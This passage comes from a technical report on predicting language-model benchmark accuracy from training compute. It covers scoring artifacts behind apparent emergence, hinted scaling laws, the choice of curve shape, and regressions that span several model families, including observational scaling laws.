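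Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the scoring method. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can appear to jump even when the chance of a correct step rises smoothly with scale, and that plotting a continuous measure mostly removes the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some discontinuities might be real.

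Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of an exact match is then p^10.

| Chance of each token being right | Exact match | Logit of exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | −3.5 |
| 80% | 10.7% | −2.1 |
| 90% | 34.9% | −0.6 |

The logits rise in nearly equal steps, even though the accuracy column seems to jump suddenly. In this idealised case, the baseline's straight line still holds, as long as the test is large enough to measure the low scores. On a 164-problem test, a model with a true accuracy of 0.6% has more than a one in three chance of solving none.

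Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their tasks, loss on the correct answers fell as small models got larger, while accuracy stayed flat. But they said the scoring didn't fully explain the sudden rises in accuracy, because these also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to match.

Later work has strengthened that reply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test, with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer). Both started to improve at about the same pretraining loss as accuracy did. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds modular arithmetic and some translation tasks to the cases that a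 change of metric does not smooth out.

The MMLU result may be partly due to the answer format. Testers almost always have models answer MMLU with letters, and a model that hasn't learned to do this will give poor probabilities as well as poor accuracy. The OLMo model fits this explanation, since it improved on MMLU when scored by completion long before it improved when scored by letters. If the same thing happened here, the threshold is real but reflects the test's format as much as the knowledge being tested.

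*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trains small models on tasks such as addition, varying only the random seed. It reports that the scores fall into two clusters, even when a continuous error score replaces exact match. Some models learn the skill and others of the same size don't. The average over seeds may therefore rise smoothly although few runs score near it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous measures. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence, but nobody can tell in advance which kind of case a new benchmark will be. A finer measure will reveal steady progress that the scoring hides, but if there is a real threshold, measurements below it may not show how fast scores will rise above it.

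### Replacing accuracy with likelihood

The commonest finer measure is the probability a model gives to a correct solution written by someone else. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) uses a version called bits per byte for mathematics and code:

bits per byte = −log2(P(reference answer)) / length of the answer in bytes

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. Lower values are better, and the measure changes long before a model solves its first problem.

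Converting this measure to accuracy requires a second curve. Will Held used this two-step method to forecast Delphi's GSM8K scores, and van Adrichem and colleagues repeated it. When they fitted both curves to only the small Delphi models, the forecast was a flat line near zero, wrong by 16 to 24 points. The floor problem had recurred in the second step, because that curve was fitted only to near-zero accuracies.

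Held had anchored the second curve with eleven stronger models from outside the ladder, and with them it fitted well. But the largest Delphi model is close to the steepest part of that curve, where small errors in bits per byte become large errors in accuracy. Also, if the developers of the outside models trained them on mathematics problems, that training affects the link between likelihood and accuracy, so a baseline meant to reflect only compute would partly reflect that training too.

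Likelihood can also fail to track ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models by their loss on reference solutions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. The ranking had no useful relation to the models' accuracy.

### Hinted scaling laws

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford keep accuracy as the measure but make the test easier by adding hints, so that even small models score above zero. The amount of help, called the hint level H, is adjustable, and H = 0 is the original test. They use three kinds of hint.

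- **Truncation** shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and leaves it to finish. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%, and at H = 1 it sees everything except the final answer.
- **Masking** also reveals part of a solution, but hides pieces throughout the text instead of cutting off the end.
- **Logit mixing** brings in a second model, the teacher, which has the full solution in its prompt. At each token, the method adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the tested model's own scores, then samples from the result. These token scores are also called logits, but they are different from the logit of an accuracy. H can go above 1, and at high values the teacher writes nearly everything.

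The researchers test every model at many hint levels and fit all the results with one equation, the joint law. In simplified form it is

accuracy = F + (A − F) × σ(β0 + β1 × log10(C) + β2 × H)

where F and A are a fitted floor and ceiling. Compute and hints enter as a weighted sum, so one can stand in for the other. If β1 were 1.5 and β2 were 3, for instance, raising the hint level by 0.5 would help as much as ten times more compute.

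To make a forecast, they fit the law to small models only, then set H to 0 and C to the large model's compute. The hinted scores show how quickly accuracy rises with compute, and the law applies that rate to the original test, where the small models scored too low to show it.

The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 FLOPs, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A hinted law fitted to models of at most 10^20 FLOPs forecast this to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. The ordinary sigmoid overshot when fitted to only the three smallest models, with 5,600 times less compute than the target. Scores near the floor constrain the slope so weakly that small changes in the data can make the forecast too high or too low.

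The target is a single model from a single seed, so one close forecast could be partly luck. The average error over different choices of small models is better evidence. With logit mixing, the researchers made nine forecasts of the same score, each from a different number of rungs, and the mean error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, in a forecast from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

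Hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and four other model families on GSM8K, AIME and HLE. But the other four families have all had post-training, so the evidence that hinting works for base models comes from Delphi and one mathematics benchmark.

### What hinting assumes

The joint law assumes that extra compute helps at the same rate at every hint level, and the evidence for this is decent but incomplete. Averaged over all the models, separate curves for each model and hint level had errors of 1.8 points for masking and 1.6 for truncation, compared with 3.1 and 3.3 for the joint law. For logit mixing, where the figures cover only Delphi, both approaches had errors of 1.7 points. On Delphi, the joint law deviates most near the floor, where the forecast depends on it. A skill that appears only without hints, such as planning a solution from scratch, could break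 the assumption without affecting the hinted scores.

The models also have to be able to use each kind of hint. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when truncation showed them the whole solution except the answer, so they made little use of what they read. Forecasts from masking were too low and those from truncation were too high, and the researchers averaged the two. This works if the errors cancel, but they may not in another domain.

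Logit mixing helps weak models more directly, but it requires a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the tested model, and it can help some models more than others. On AIME, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models' scores for different tokens were closer together, so the teacher more often changed which token was chosen. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely corrected this, although the researchers chose the correction after seeing the problem and tried it only on AIME.

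A hint is useful only if it separates models that would otherwise score the same. To check this, van Adrichem and colleagues simulated a hint that supplies the right answer with probability H. Every model that scored zero without hints then got the same score at each hint level, and the forecast did not improve. They also proved that hinting adds no information if a model's hinted score depends only on its unhinted score.

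Hints contain domain knowledge, as do the worked examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, though hints give stronger help. They don't count as targeting in the sense that matters most here, because they don't change the model's training. Fine-tuning small models on the task could also raise their near-zero scores, but it would defeat the purpose because it changes the models. The baseline should use the forecast at H = 0, never a hinted score.

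The outside help can still affect that forecast. The teacher on Delphi was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and a teacher trained more on one domain than another could distort the two domains' slopes by different amounts. Truncation and masking need no teacher, but they need correct solutions with clear reasoning. These are easy to obtain for mathematics and harder for domains such as literary judgement or factual recall, where a partial solution either gives the answer away or hardly helps.

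Hint levels also have no common unit across domains. Half a proof and half a program give different amounts of help, so β2 cannot be compared between them. Comparing β1 is valid only if the hints in both domains leave the effect of compute unchanged. It is sensible to test the method first on a ladder whose larger models already score well in the domain, hiding those scores and checking whether the hinted law recovers the slope.

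## Fitting accuracy to compute within one model family

Once every model on a ladder has a score in every domain, we fit a curve to each domain's scores and read off its slope and midpoint. Fitting one family at a time keeps differences between training recipes out of the result. We still have to choose the shape of the curve, and several shapes can fit the same few scores but give quite different forecasts.

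### Two invented domains

Suppose we test two models from one family, trained with 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, in two domains, K and M. The domains and scores are invented, and guessing scores zero on both tests.

| Domain | Score at 10^22 | Score at 10^23 | Logits | Slope | Midpoint (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 40% | 55% | −0.41 and 0.20 | 0.61 | 10^22.7 |
| M | 10% | 20% | −2.20 and −1.39 | 0.81 | 10^24.7 |

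The slopes and midpoints come from the same calculation as those for the Llama-2 models in the first section. K starts at a logit of −0.41 and gains 0.61 per tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches zero after 0.41 / 0.61 ≈ 0.7 tenfold steps, which puts its midpoint at 10^22.7. M needs 2.20 / 0.81 ≈ 2.7 steps.

M therefore has the steeper slope and the later midpoint. K's accuracy rose more in percentage points, by 15 against 10, but M's odds of a right answer rose 2.25-fold, from 1:9 to 1:4, while K's rose only 1.8-fold. K's midpoint lies between the two models, so it is hardly a forecast. M's midpoint is at about 50 times the compute of the larger model, and that estimate is right only if the curve keeps its shape up to that point.

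### Four kinds of curve

**Logistic in log compute.** The baseline uses this curve, which is a straight line in logits. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, whether the model is weak or strong. That is a reasonable assumption if the questions' difficulties are spread symmetrically around the middle. It fails on a test with many easy questions and a long tail of hard ones, where scores rise quickly and then slowly. A logistic curve fitted to the early scores will overestimate the later ones.

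**Power law in log accuracy.** The Apple team whose work came up in earlier sections uses

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, A sets the position of the curve and α sets how fast it rises. Like the logistic curve, it has two parameters and an S shape. A power law in accuracy itself would not do, because it can only flatten as compute grows, while the curves for ARC-Easy (the easier half of the ARC science questions) and HellaSwag bend upwards first.

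The two S-curves are closer than they look. On the logit scale, the slope of the power law at any point is

2.3 × α × (−ln Q) / (1 − Q)

Near 100% accuracy, the last two factors cancel, so the slope approaches 2.3α and the curve behaves like a logistic. The slope is 1.4 times that value at 50% accuracy and 2.6 times at 10%, so the power law falls towards zero faster than the logistic. Both curves can fit the invented scores exactly, and the table shows their values elsewhere.

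| Compute (FLOPs) | K, logistic | K, power law | M, logistic | M, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 27% | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| 10^24 | 69% | 68% | 36% | 32% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 78% | 56% | 46% |

The choice barely matters for K, but for M it makes a 10-point difference at 10^25 FLOPs and moves the midpoint from 10^24.7 to 10^25.4, more than four times as much compute. It also affects which domain looks steeper. The exponent α is 0.19 for K and 0.16 for M, so comparing exponents would reverse the domains' ranking.

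**Broken power law.** Caballero and colleagues proposed this more flexible curve, which is made of power-law stretches joined by smooth bends. With one bend it is

Q = a + b × C^(−c0) × (1 + (C / d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

Here d is the compute at which the curve bends, f is how gradual the bend is, c0 and c1 control the steepness on either side, and a and b set the level and scale. These six parameters let the curve follow a score that speeds up partway or even falls, which neither S-curve can do, but they may mean very little. When the Apple team fitted this curve to its own results, all twelve bends were at more compute than its largest model had used. The fitted curve for GSM8K eventually levels off at an accuracy of 152%. The curve may forecast well over a short distance, but we can't use it to estimate the maximum accuracy.

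Researchers can also fit accuracy to compute in two stages, with one curve predicting loss from compute and a second predicting accuracy from loss. As with the Delphi forecasts in the previous section, this method can use models too weak to answer anything, but the second curve can magnify errors from the first. The second curve also depends on which text the researchers use to measure loss.

### The Apple forecasts

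*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025) tests the last three of these curves on models trained for the purpose. The 130 training runs covered 48 compute budgets and five token-to-parameter ratios. The largest model had 17.6 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^22 FLOPs.

For the main forecasts, the team used 20 tokens per parameter and fitted each curve to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. It then predicted the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points. The last two columns come from a version of the power law with an adjustable ceiling.

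| Benchmark | What it tests | Power law | Broken power law | Power law with ceiling | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 1.86 | 5.55 | 1.43 | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.66 | 100% |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 100% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1.51 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 90% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday passages | 2.98 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 91% |
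| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.19 | 3.63 | 1.22 | 78% |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.66 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 51% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 2.59 | 4.24 | 2.90 | 100% |
| Lambada | A passage's last word | 2.58 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 95% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 5.59 | 8.07 | 6.35 | 100% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.71 | 2.93 | 1.25 | 100% |
| LBPP | Harder short programs | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 100% |
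| Average | | 2.03 | 2.54 | 1.50 | |

The simple power law has a lower average error than the broken one (2.0 points versus 2.5), but each has the lower error on six benchmarks. The broken law's six include PIQA, HellaSwag and Lambada, where the fitted ceiling is below 100% and looks plausible. Adding that ceiling to the simple law gives it the lower error on PIQA and HellaSwag. For benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, an extra parameter seems more useful as a ceiling than as a bend.

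The fitting method also affects the error. When the fitted ceiling is 100%, the power law with a ceiling is the same equation as the plain one, yet its error is lower on LBPP (0.70 versus 1.54) and higher on GSM8K (6.35 versus 5.59). This is probably because the team fitted the plain version with ordinary least squares and the version with a ceiling using a method that gives outliers less weight.

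The direct curves also gave better forecasts than the two-stage fits. Their mean error was 1.5 points for the power law and 2.0 for the broken power law, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two-stage fits with a linear and a logistic second step. On ARC-Challenge, the logistic two-stage fit matched the smaller models better than the broken power law did but gave a worse forecast. Two-stage fits were also more sensitive to how much of the compute range the team used for fitting. The averages in this comparison match those for five tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), so it appears to cover no mathematics or code. It also doesn't establish which method is better for weak models, whose near-zero scores constrain a direct curve very little.

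The Apple team did not test the baseline's curve, a logistic in log compute. It fitted logistic curves only from loss to accuracy. We therefore can't compare the baseline's curve with the power law on these models from the published fits, but the team has released its scores, so anyone could make the comparison.

**Tokens per parameter and repeated attempts.** The team also fitted a version that treats parameters N and tokens D separately:

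−ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

The mean error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which either used more than 6 × 10^21 FLOPs or had 160 tokens per parameter. The fitted constants imply that overtraining lowers accuracy more in some domains than in others. At the largest model's compute, going from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter would lower the GSM8K score by about 7 points but the HumanEval score by only about 3. If a family uses the same number of tokens at every size, as Pythia does, its smaller models have more tokens per parameter, and this will distort its mathematics and coding slopes by different amounts.

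For code, the slope also depends on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. A model is more likely to solve a HumanEval problem at least once if it gets more attempts, and the team found that extra attempts help more when the model was trained with more compute. Coding slopes are therefore comparable only if every model gets the same number of attempts.

### What the mathematics curve measures

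The main problem with using the GSM8K curve as a baseline is that the Apple training mixture targeted mathematics. The mixture was 75% filtered web text, 15% source code and 10% OpenMathReasoning, a dataset whose creators used it to build mathematical reasoning models. This counts as high targeting under the grading scheme in the section on choosing base models. GSM8K also has the largest forecasting error of the twelve benchmarks, but that is a lesser problem.

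The scores are consistent with that grade. The ratio of absolute to relative error implies that the held-out models averaged about 58% on GSM8K, with at most 3.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% with more than twice as much compute. Delphi's strict answer-format scoring may explain some of the gap, but the mathematics data probably explains a large part of it.

A second set of Apple models allows a more direct comparison. The team repeated the experiment with C4, a collection of filtered web pages, in place of the main mixture. It trained these models at 44 compute budgets from 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, with the same setup and 20 tokens per parameter. The C4 models scored at chance on mathematics and code, whereas the formula fitted to the main mixture implies about 38% on GSM8K at the largest budget.

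On eight other tests, the C4 models scored more than 10 points above chance. The team describes the power law's fit to these as good but gives no error figures, and it made no forecasts for larger C4 models. In general subjects, then, the curve seems to keep its shape when the training data changes, but its slope and midpoint may change. Mathematics has no C4 curve for comparison. A useful mathematics baseline would need models trained on a mixture that includes ordinary mathematical writing but no collection of solved problems, and neither set of models was trained on such a mixture.

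### Are these fits reliable?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* challenges this approach by re-examining 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of web text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

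That figure doesn't mean that 61% of domains lack a usable baseline, because the researchers tested the step from loss to score, not from compute to score. They counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of loss turned its curve into a straight line, so tasks that an S-curve described better were classed as irregular. A logistic baseline could handle some of the irregular tasks, but not those whose scores fall or show no trend.

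The 2025 paper also draws evidence from changes in the experiment. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both the Gadre study and *DataDecide*, three behaved differently. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in *DataDecide* because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. On MMLU, scores improved in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

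The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. When the researchers measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama, another web collection, reached good scores on the conversational test CoQA sooner than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on programming languages, the models trained on C4 reached good scores sooner.

A controlled recipe solves part of this problem. Fitting accuracy directly to compute removes the confusion caused by the choice of text for measuring loss. Using the same prompt, answer format and set of options for every model prevents the CommonsenseQA problem within a study, and covering a wide range of compute prevents the BoolQ problem.

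But the Gadre models also came from controlled experiments, and most of their tasks still failed the test. The Apple team chose twelve popular benchmarks on which larger models were already known to do better, and warns that other benchmarks may show steps or reversals. Its results show that one training recipe can give smooth curves on benchmarks like these, but not that a new domain will have such a curve or that its slope will be the same under another recipe.

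Some evidence also supports fitting one family at a time. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves from loss to accuracy on 66 tasks, using training runs on 24 datasets. Even when given the true loss, the curves had an average error of 3.56 points. The error was about four times as high on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, two families left out of the fit, as on new runs of models included in it. Broken power laws did about as badly on those two families.

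Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%, and its average error was only 1.99 points. The network needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, but this also means it has no slope or midpoint to compare across domains. It also forecasts later checkpoints of a model already in training, which is easier than predicting a larger model from smaller ones.

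### Badly tuned small models

Some of the irregularity may come from how researchers train their smallest models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. At each scale, they tried different configurations of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. No law was visible when they used the best of four configurations. With the best of 64, the law was clear but gave poor forecasts, and it was accurate only with the best of 256.

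Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If developers put the same effort into tuning every model in a family, the smallest models will therefore tend to fall furthest short of their best performance. This makes the slope of accuracy against compute too steep, and may do so in every domain.

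These experiments measured loss, not accuracy, and their models are far smaller than most of those in the Apple or Delphi ladders. Lourie and colleagues connect loss to ability by citing earlier work that found models with equal loss have equal capabilities when trained on the same data. If that holds, better tuning should also make accuracy curves more regular within a family. It wouldn't help when comparing families trained on different data.

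### Checking a fit

A fit should pass three checks before anyone compares its slope or midpoint with another domain's.

**Holding out the largest models tests the extrapolation.** This means fitting the curve without the one or two largest models, forecasting their scores and measuring the error. The gap in compute between the fitted and held-out models should be similar to the gap the baseline has to cover later. Success over a factor of 6.7, as in the Apple study, is weak support for an extrapolation over a factor of 1,000. The test is impossible with only two models, as in the invented example, because the one that remains can't determine a slope.

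An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the fitted parameters are right. On WebQS, the power law with a ceiling had an error of only 0.28 points, but its fitted ceiling was 51%, which the Apple team considers unlikely to be correct. None of the models in the fit scored close enough to the true ceiling to show where it was.

**Put intervals on the slope and midpoint.** The usual method is to resample the questions:

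1. Draw a new test of the same length from the original questions, allowing repeats.
2. Rescore every model on that same draw, since models tend to find the same questions easy.
3. Refit the curve and record its slope and midpoint.
4. Repeat about a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the ladder has several random seeds at each budget, the resampling used to compute intervals should include them too. The Apple team reports average errors without such intervals and lists this as a limitation. Intervals can be tested against the true scores. In the Hu study, the neural network's intervals were meant to contain 80% of the true scores and contained 77.6%.

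The standard error of a logit, about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) for n questions and accuracy p, gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the slopes for K and M. If each test has 500 questions and we treat the scores as independent, the slopes are 0.61 ± 0.13 and 0.81 ± 0.19. The difference of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.23, so it could easily be due to chance. Establishing a difference of this size would take about 2,300 questions per test. Resampling would probably give somewhat narrower intervals, because both models answer the same questions.

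The midpoints are much easier to tell apart. They differ by a factor of about 100 in compute, while one standard error is a factor of about 1.3 for K and about 3 for M.

The comparison of slopes depends on the choice of curve. The power law already put M's midpoint at even higher compute and reversed the order of the exponents. A ceiling can also change the comparison, as it did with HellaSwag in the first section. If flawed questions limited K to 80%, its two scores would give a slope of 0.79, close to M's, instead of 0.61, while its midpoint would hardly move. These data support the conclusion that M needs far more compute than K to reach 50%, but not that M improves faster with each tenfold increase in compute.

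## Combining many model families in one regression

A family of three or four models is rarely enough to estimate a slope precisely. Putting every available base model into one regression provides more data, but families convert compute into scores at very different rates. The six models in this table, from Ruan and colleagues' collection, all used between 7 × 10^22 and 10 × 10^22 FLOPs.

| Model | Compute (FLOPs) | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
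|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 76.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 7.2 × 10^22 | 71.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama-13B | 7.8 × 10^22 | 80.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 8.0 × 10^22 | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 77.7% | 12.8% |
| StarCoderBase | 9.3 × 10^22 | 47.2% | 34.1% |

DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder are code models whose developers prioritized programming over everyday language. At the rate HumanEval scores rise with compute between the two Llama-2 models, closing the gap between OPT-66B and DeepSeek-Coder would take 10,000 times as much compute. A single regression line through all such models mixes the effects of scale and training recipe.

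### What family intercepts and slopes do

The usual remedy is to let the line differ between families. For a model from family f, the score in domain d becomes

logit score = a(d, f) + b(d, f) × log10(C) + error

There are three ways to fit this. We can give all families the same intercept a and slope b, which is the single line. We can give each family its own intercept but one shared slope. Or we can give each family its own intercept and slope, which amounts to fitting each family separately.

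With free family intercepts and a shared slope, only comparisons between models of the same family affect the slope. If one family is better than another at every scale, its intercept absorbs the whole advantage. A family with only one model provides no information about the slope, because its intercept can be set to fit that model exactly.

Eight of Meta's Llama base models from three generations show how much the choice matters. The slopes below come from the scores and compute figures that Ruan and colleagues list, with the HellaSwag scores corrected for guessing.

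| Fit | HumanEval slope | HellaSwag slope |
|---|---|---|
| One line through all eight models | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Family intercepts, shared slope | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Llama 1 alone (four models) | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 alone (two models) | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 alone (two models) | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Coding appears two and a half times as responsive to compute as everyday language when a single line is fitted to all three families, but only about 1.3 times as responsive when each family has its own intercept. The gap comes from Llama 3, which used the most compute. At equal compute and with the shared slopes, it is 0.52 above Llama 2 on HumanEval and 0.36 below it on HellaSwag. The single line treats both differences as effects of compute, so it is too steep for HumanEval and too flat for HellaSwag. Meta probably shifted the training data towards code between the two generations. It also trained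 even the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, far past the compute-optimal point.

Giving each family its own intercept leaves open whether the families should share a slope. On HumanEval, the three family slopes each have a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 because the benchmark has few problems, so the slopes could easily be equal. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so question sampling can't explain the gap between the slopes of 0.54 for Llama 1 and 0.73 for Llama 2. A shared slope on HellaSwag would average over a real but modest difference between families.

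Family intercepts also give the domain a different midpoint for each model family. With the shared slope, the HumanEval midpoint is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOPs for Llama 1, 1.9 × 10^25 for Llama 2 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Llama 3.

### Observational scaling laws

A regression that fits a separate intercept and slope for each family on each benchmark soon runs short of data. Ruan and colleagues had scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models in 21 families, so this regression would need 336 intercepts and slopes. Some of those families had only one model.

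They get around this by assuming that benchmark scores reflect a handful of underlying capabilities. The resulting relationship is called an observational scaling law because researchers fit it to existing models from many developers instead of training their own. It has three equations, and the dot in each means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the results.

**Benchmarks as combinations of capabilities.** Each model has a short list of capability scores, S, and its score B on a standard benchmark is a weighted sum of them:

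B ≈ γ · S

The researchers find the weights using principal component analysis. It finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first is close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so the researchers call it general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third emphasises mostly programming.

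**Capabilities as functions of compute.** Within family f, each capability is a straight line in log compute:

S ≈ θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

Here θ_f and ν_f have one entry for each capability and describe the family's efficiency, the rate at which it turns compute into capability. The lines fitted the first component well, with R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) above 0.9 in families with a consistent recipe. They fitted the second and third components less well. Evidence from 2026, covered in the section on post-training gains, suggests that only the first component rises clearly with compute.

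**A new task as a function of capabilities.** The accuracy Y on some other, usually harder, task follows a logistic curve:

logit(Y) ≈ β · S + α

The regression also allows this curve to level off at a floor of up to 20% accuracy instead of zero, though the best-fitting floor was zero in most experiments.

Putting the second equation into the third gives

logit(Y) ≈ (β · θ_f) × log(C) + (β · ν_f + α)

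which is the family-by-family line again, with slope β · θ_f. The saving is in the number of parameters. With three capabilities, a family has six numbers however many benchmarks there are, and a new task adds only four. For a baseline, this assumes that a family's slope in, say, chemistry follows from how three broad capabilities grow in that family, even if nobody has checked chemistry itself.

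Another problem is that substituting the second equation into the first makes raw accuracy on each standard benchmark linear in log compute, which cannot hold near the floor or the ceiling. Accuracy is already flat for small models on MMLU and GSM8K, and for large models on HellaSwag and Winogrande. Averaging across benchmarks lets the first component rise smoothly over about five orders of magnitude in compute, but that averaging is not available for a single domain.

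### How well the predictions held

Ruan and colleagues fitted their laws to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. For most tasks, they split the models at the training compute of Llama-2-7B, which put 47 models in the fit and 30 in the test.

The researchers first tried tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The capability scores predicted the stronger models' accuracy well, even where the models in the fit did little better than guessing. Compute alone did much worse. For arithmetic, the researchers made the test harder by lowering the compute limit to a quarter of its earlier value and leaving GSM8K out of the capability scores. When they varied the dividing line between the models in the fit and the stronger models, three components gave much lower overall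 error than compute in seven of eight set-ups.

Compute predicted performance reasonably well on one test, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks whose scores the researchers averaged. They suggest that averaging over so many tasks removes noise. It may also cancel some differences between families' training recipes, since a family's data rarely favours every task. Either explanation is a reason to measure a domain with several benchmarks.

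The models in this work are now old. In the original tests, the researchers used results from weaker instruction-tuned models to predict how the strongest models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, would perform on two collections of agent tasks. In May 2024 they published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on future models. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 new base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. The forecasts were accurate for the emergent tasks. For GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning they were somewhat off, but still better than forecasts based on compute.

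Fixing the formulas in advance rules out the most obvious kind of overfitting, but the test covers only four months of releases, and the newer models resembled the old ones in many ways. Several developers have since put far more task-like data into the late stages of pretraining, which could change relations between benchmarks that held in 2024.

### What the capability scores identify

The third equation relates scores to other scores, as the GPT-4 forecast shows most clearly. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, but the forecast needed only the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. The equation can therefore be exactly right without showing how either set of scores changes with compute.

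Suppose a developer doubles the share of code in pretraining. The model's HumanEval score rises, its capability scores shift, and the law correctly forecasts better results on other programming tasks. The forecast would be the same if the HumanEval gain had come from ten times more compute. The second equation separates these causes by putting the effect of the data change into ν_f or θ_f, along with the effects of architecture, data quality and any task data hidden in pretraining. "Efficiency" therefore covers everything about a family other than its compute, including the targeting that a baseline is meant to exclude.

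A model's compute efficiency also depends on the benchmark. Ruan and colleagues convert a model's capability into the number of FLOPs a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it. The same conversion works with a single benchmark and the Llama-2 lines from the first section. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's HumanEval score corresponds to about 4.3 × 10^24 Llama-2 FLOPs, more than 50 times its actual training compute. Its HellaSwag score corresponds to about 1.2 × 10^21, nearly 70 times less than its training compute. The HellaSwag figure is very rough because it extends the line far below the smallest Llama-2 model, but DeepSeek-Coder is clearly less efficient than Llama 2 on that benchmark.

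The preregistered formulas come closer to a baseline, since they express each task in Llama-2-equivalent compute. The midpoints here follow from their published coefficients.

| Task | Slope | Midpoint (Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Questions in Persian | 2.32 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

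These are difficulties for a model built like Llama 2. Persian comes last at least partly because Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on English.

The weights behind a forecast don't show cause and effect either. The formula for predicting subtraction performance gives a weight of 34 to XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, and 20 to HumanEval, but −8 to Winogrande, a similar pronoun test in English. Scores on these benchmarks rise and fall together, so the regression can spread the weight among them in odd ways and still predict well.

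Ruan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that their laws do not apply to pretraining questions the way ordinary compute scaling laws do, and that they do not account for leaked test questions or for differences in efficiency within a model family.

### Sharing the slopes

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, describe the earlier regressions as either too rigid or too loose. A 2024 model by Owen gives all families the same intercept and slope, which is the single line. The version with separate intercepts and slopes needs several models from a family before it can predict another. Sloth takes the middle option. Each family has its own intercept for each underlying skill, and all families share the slopes:

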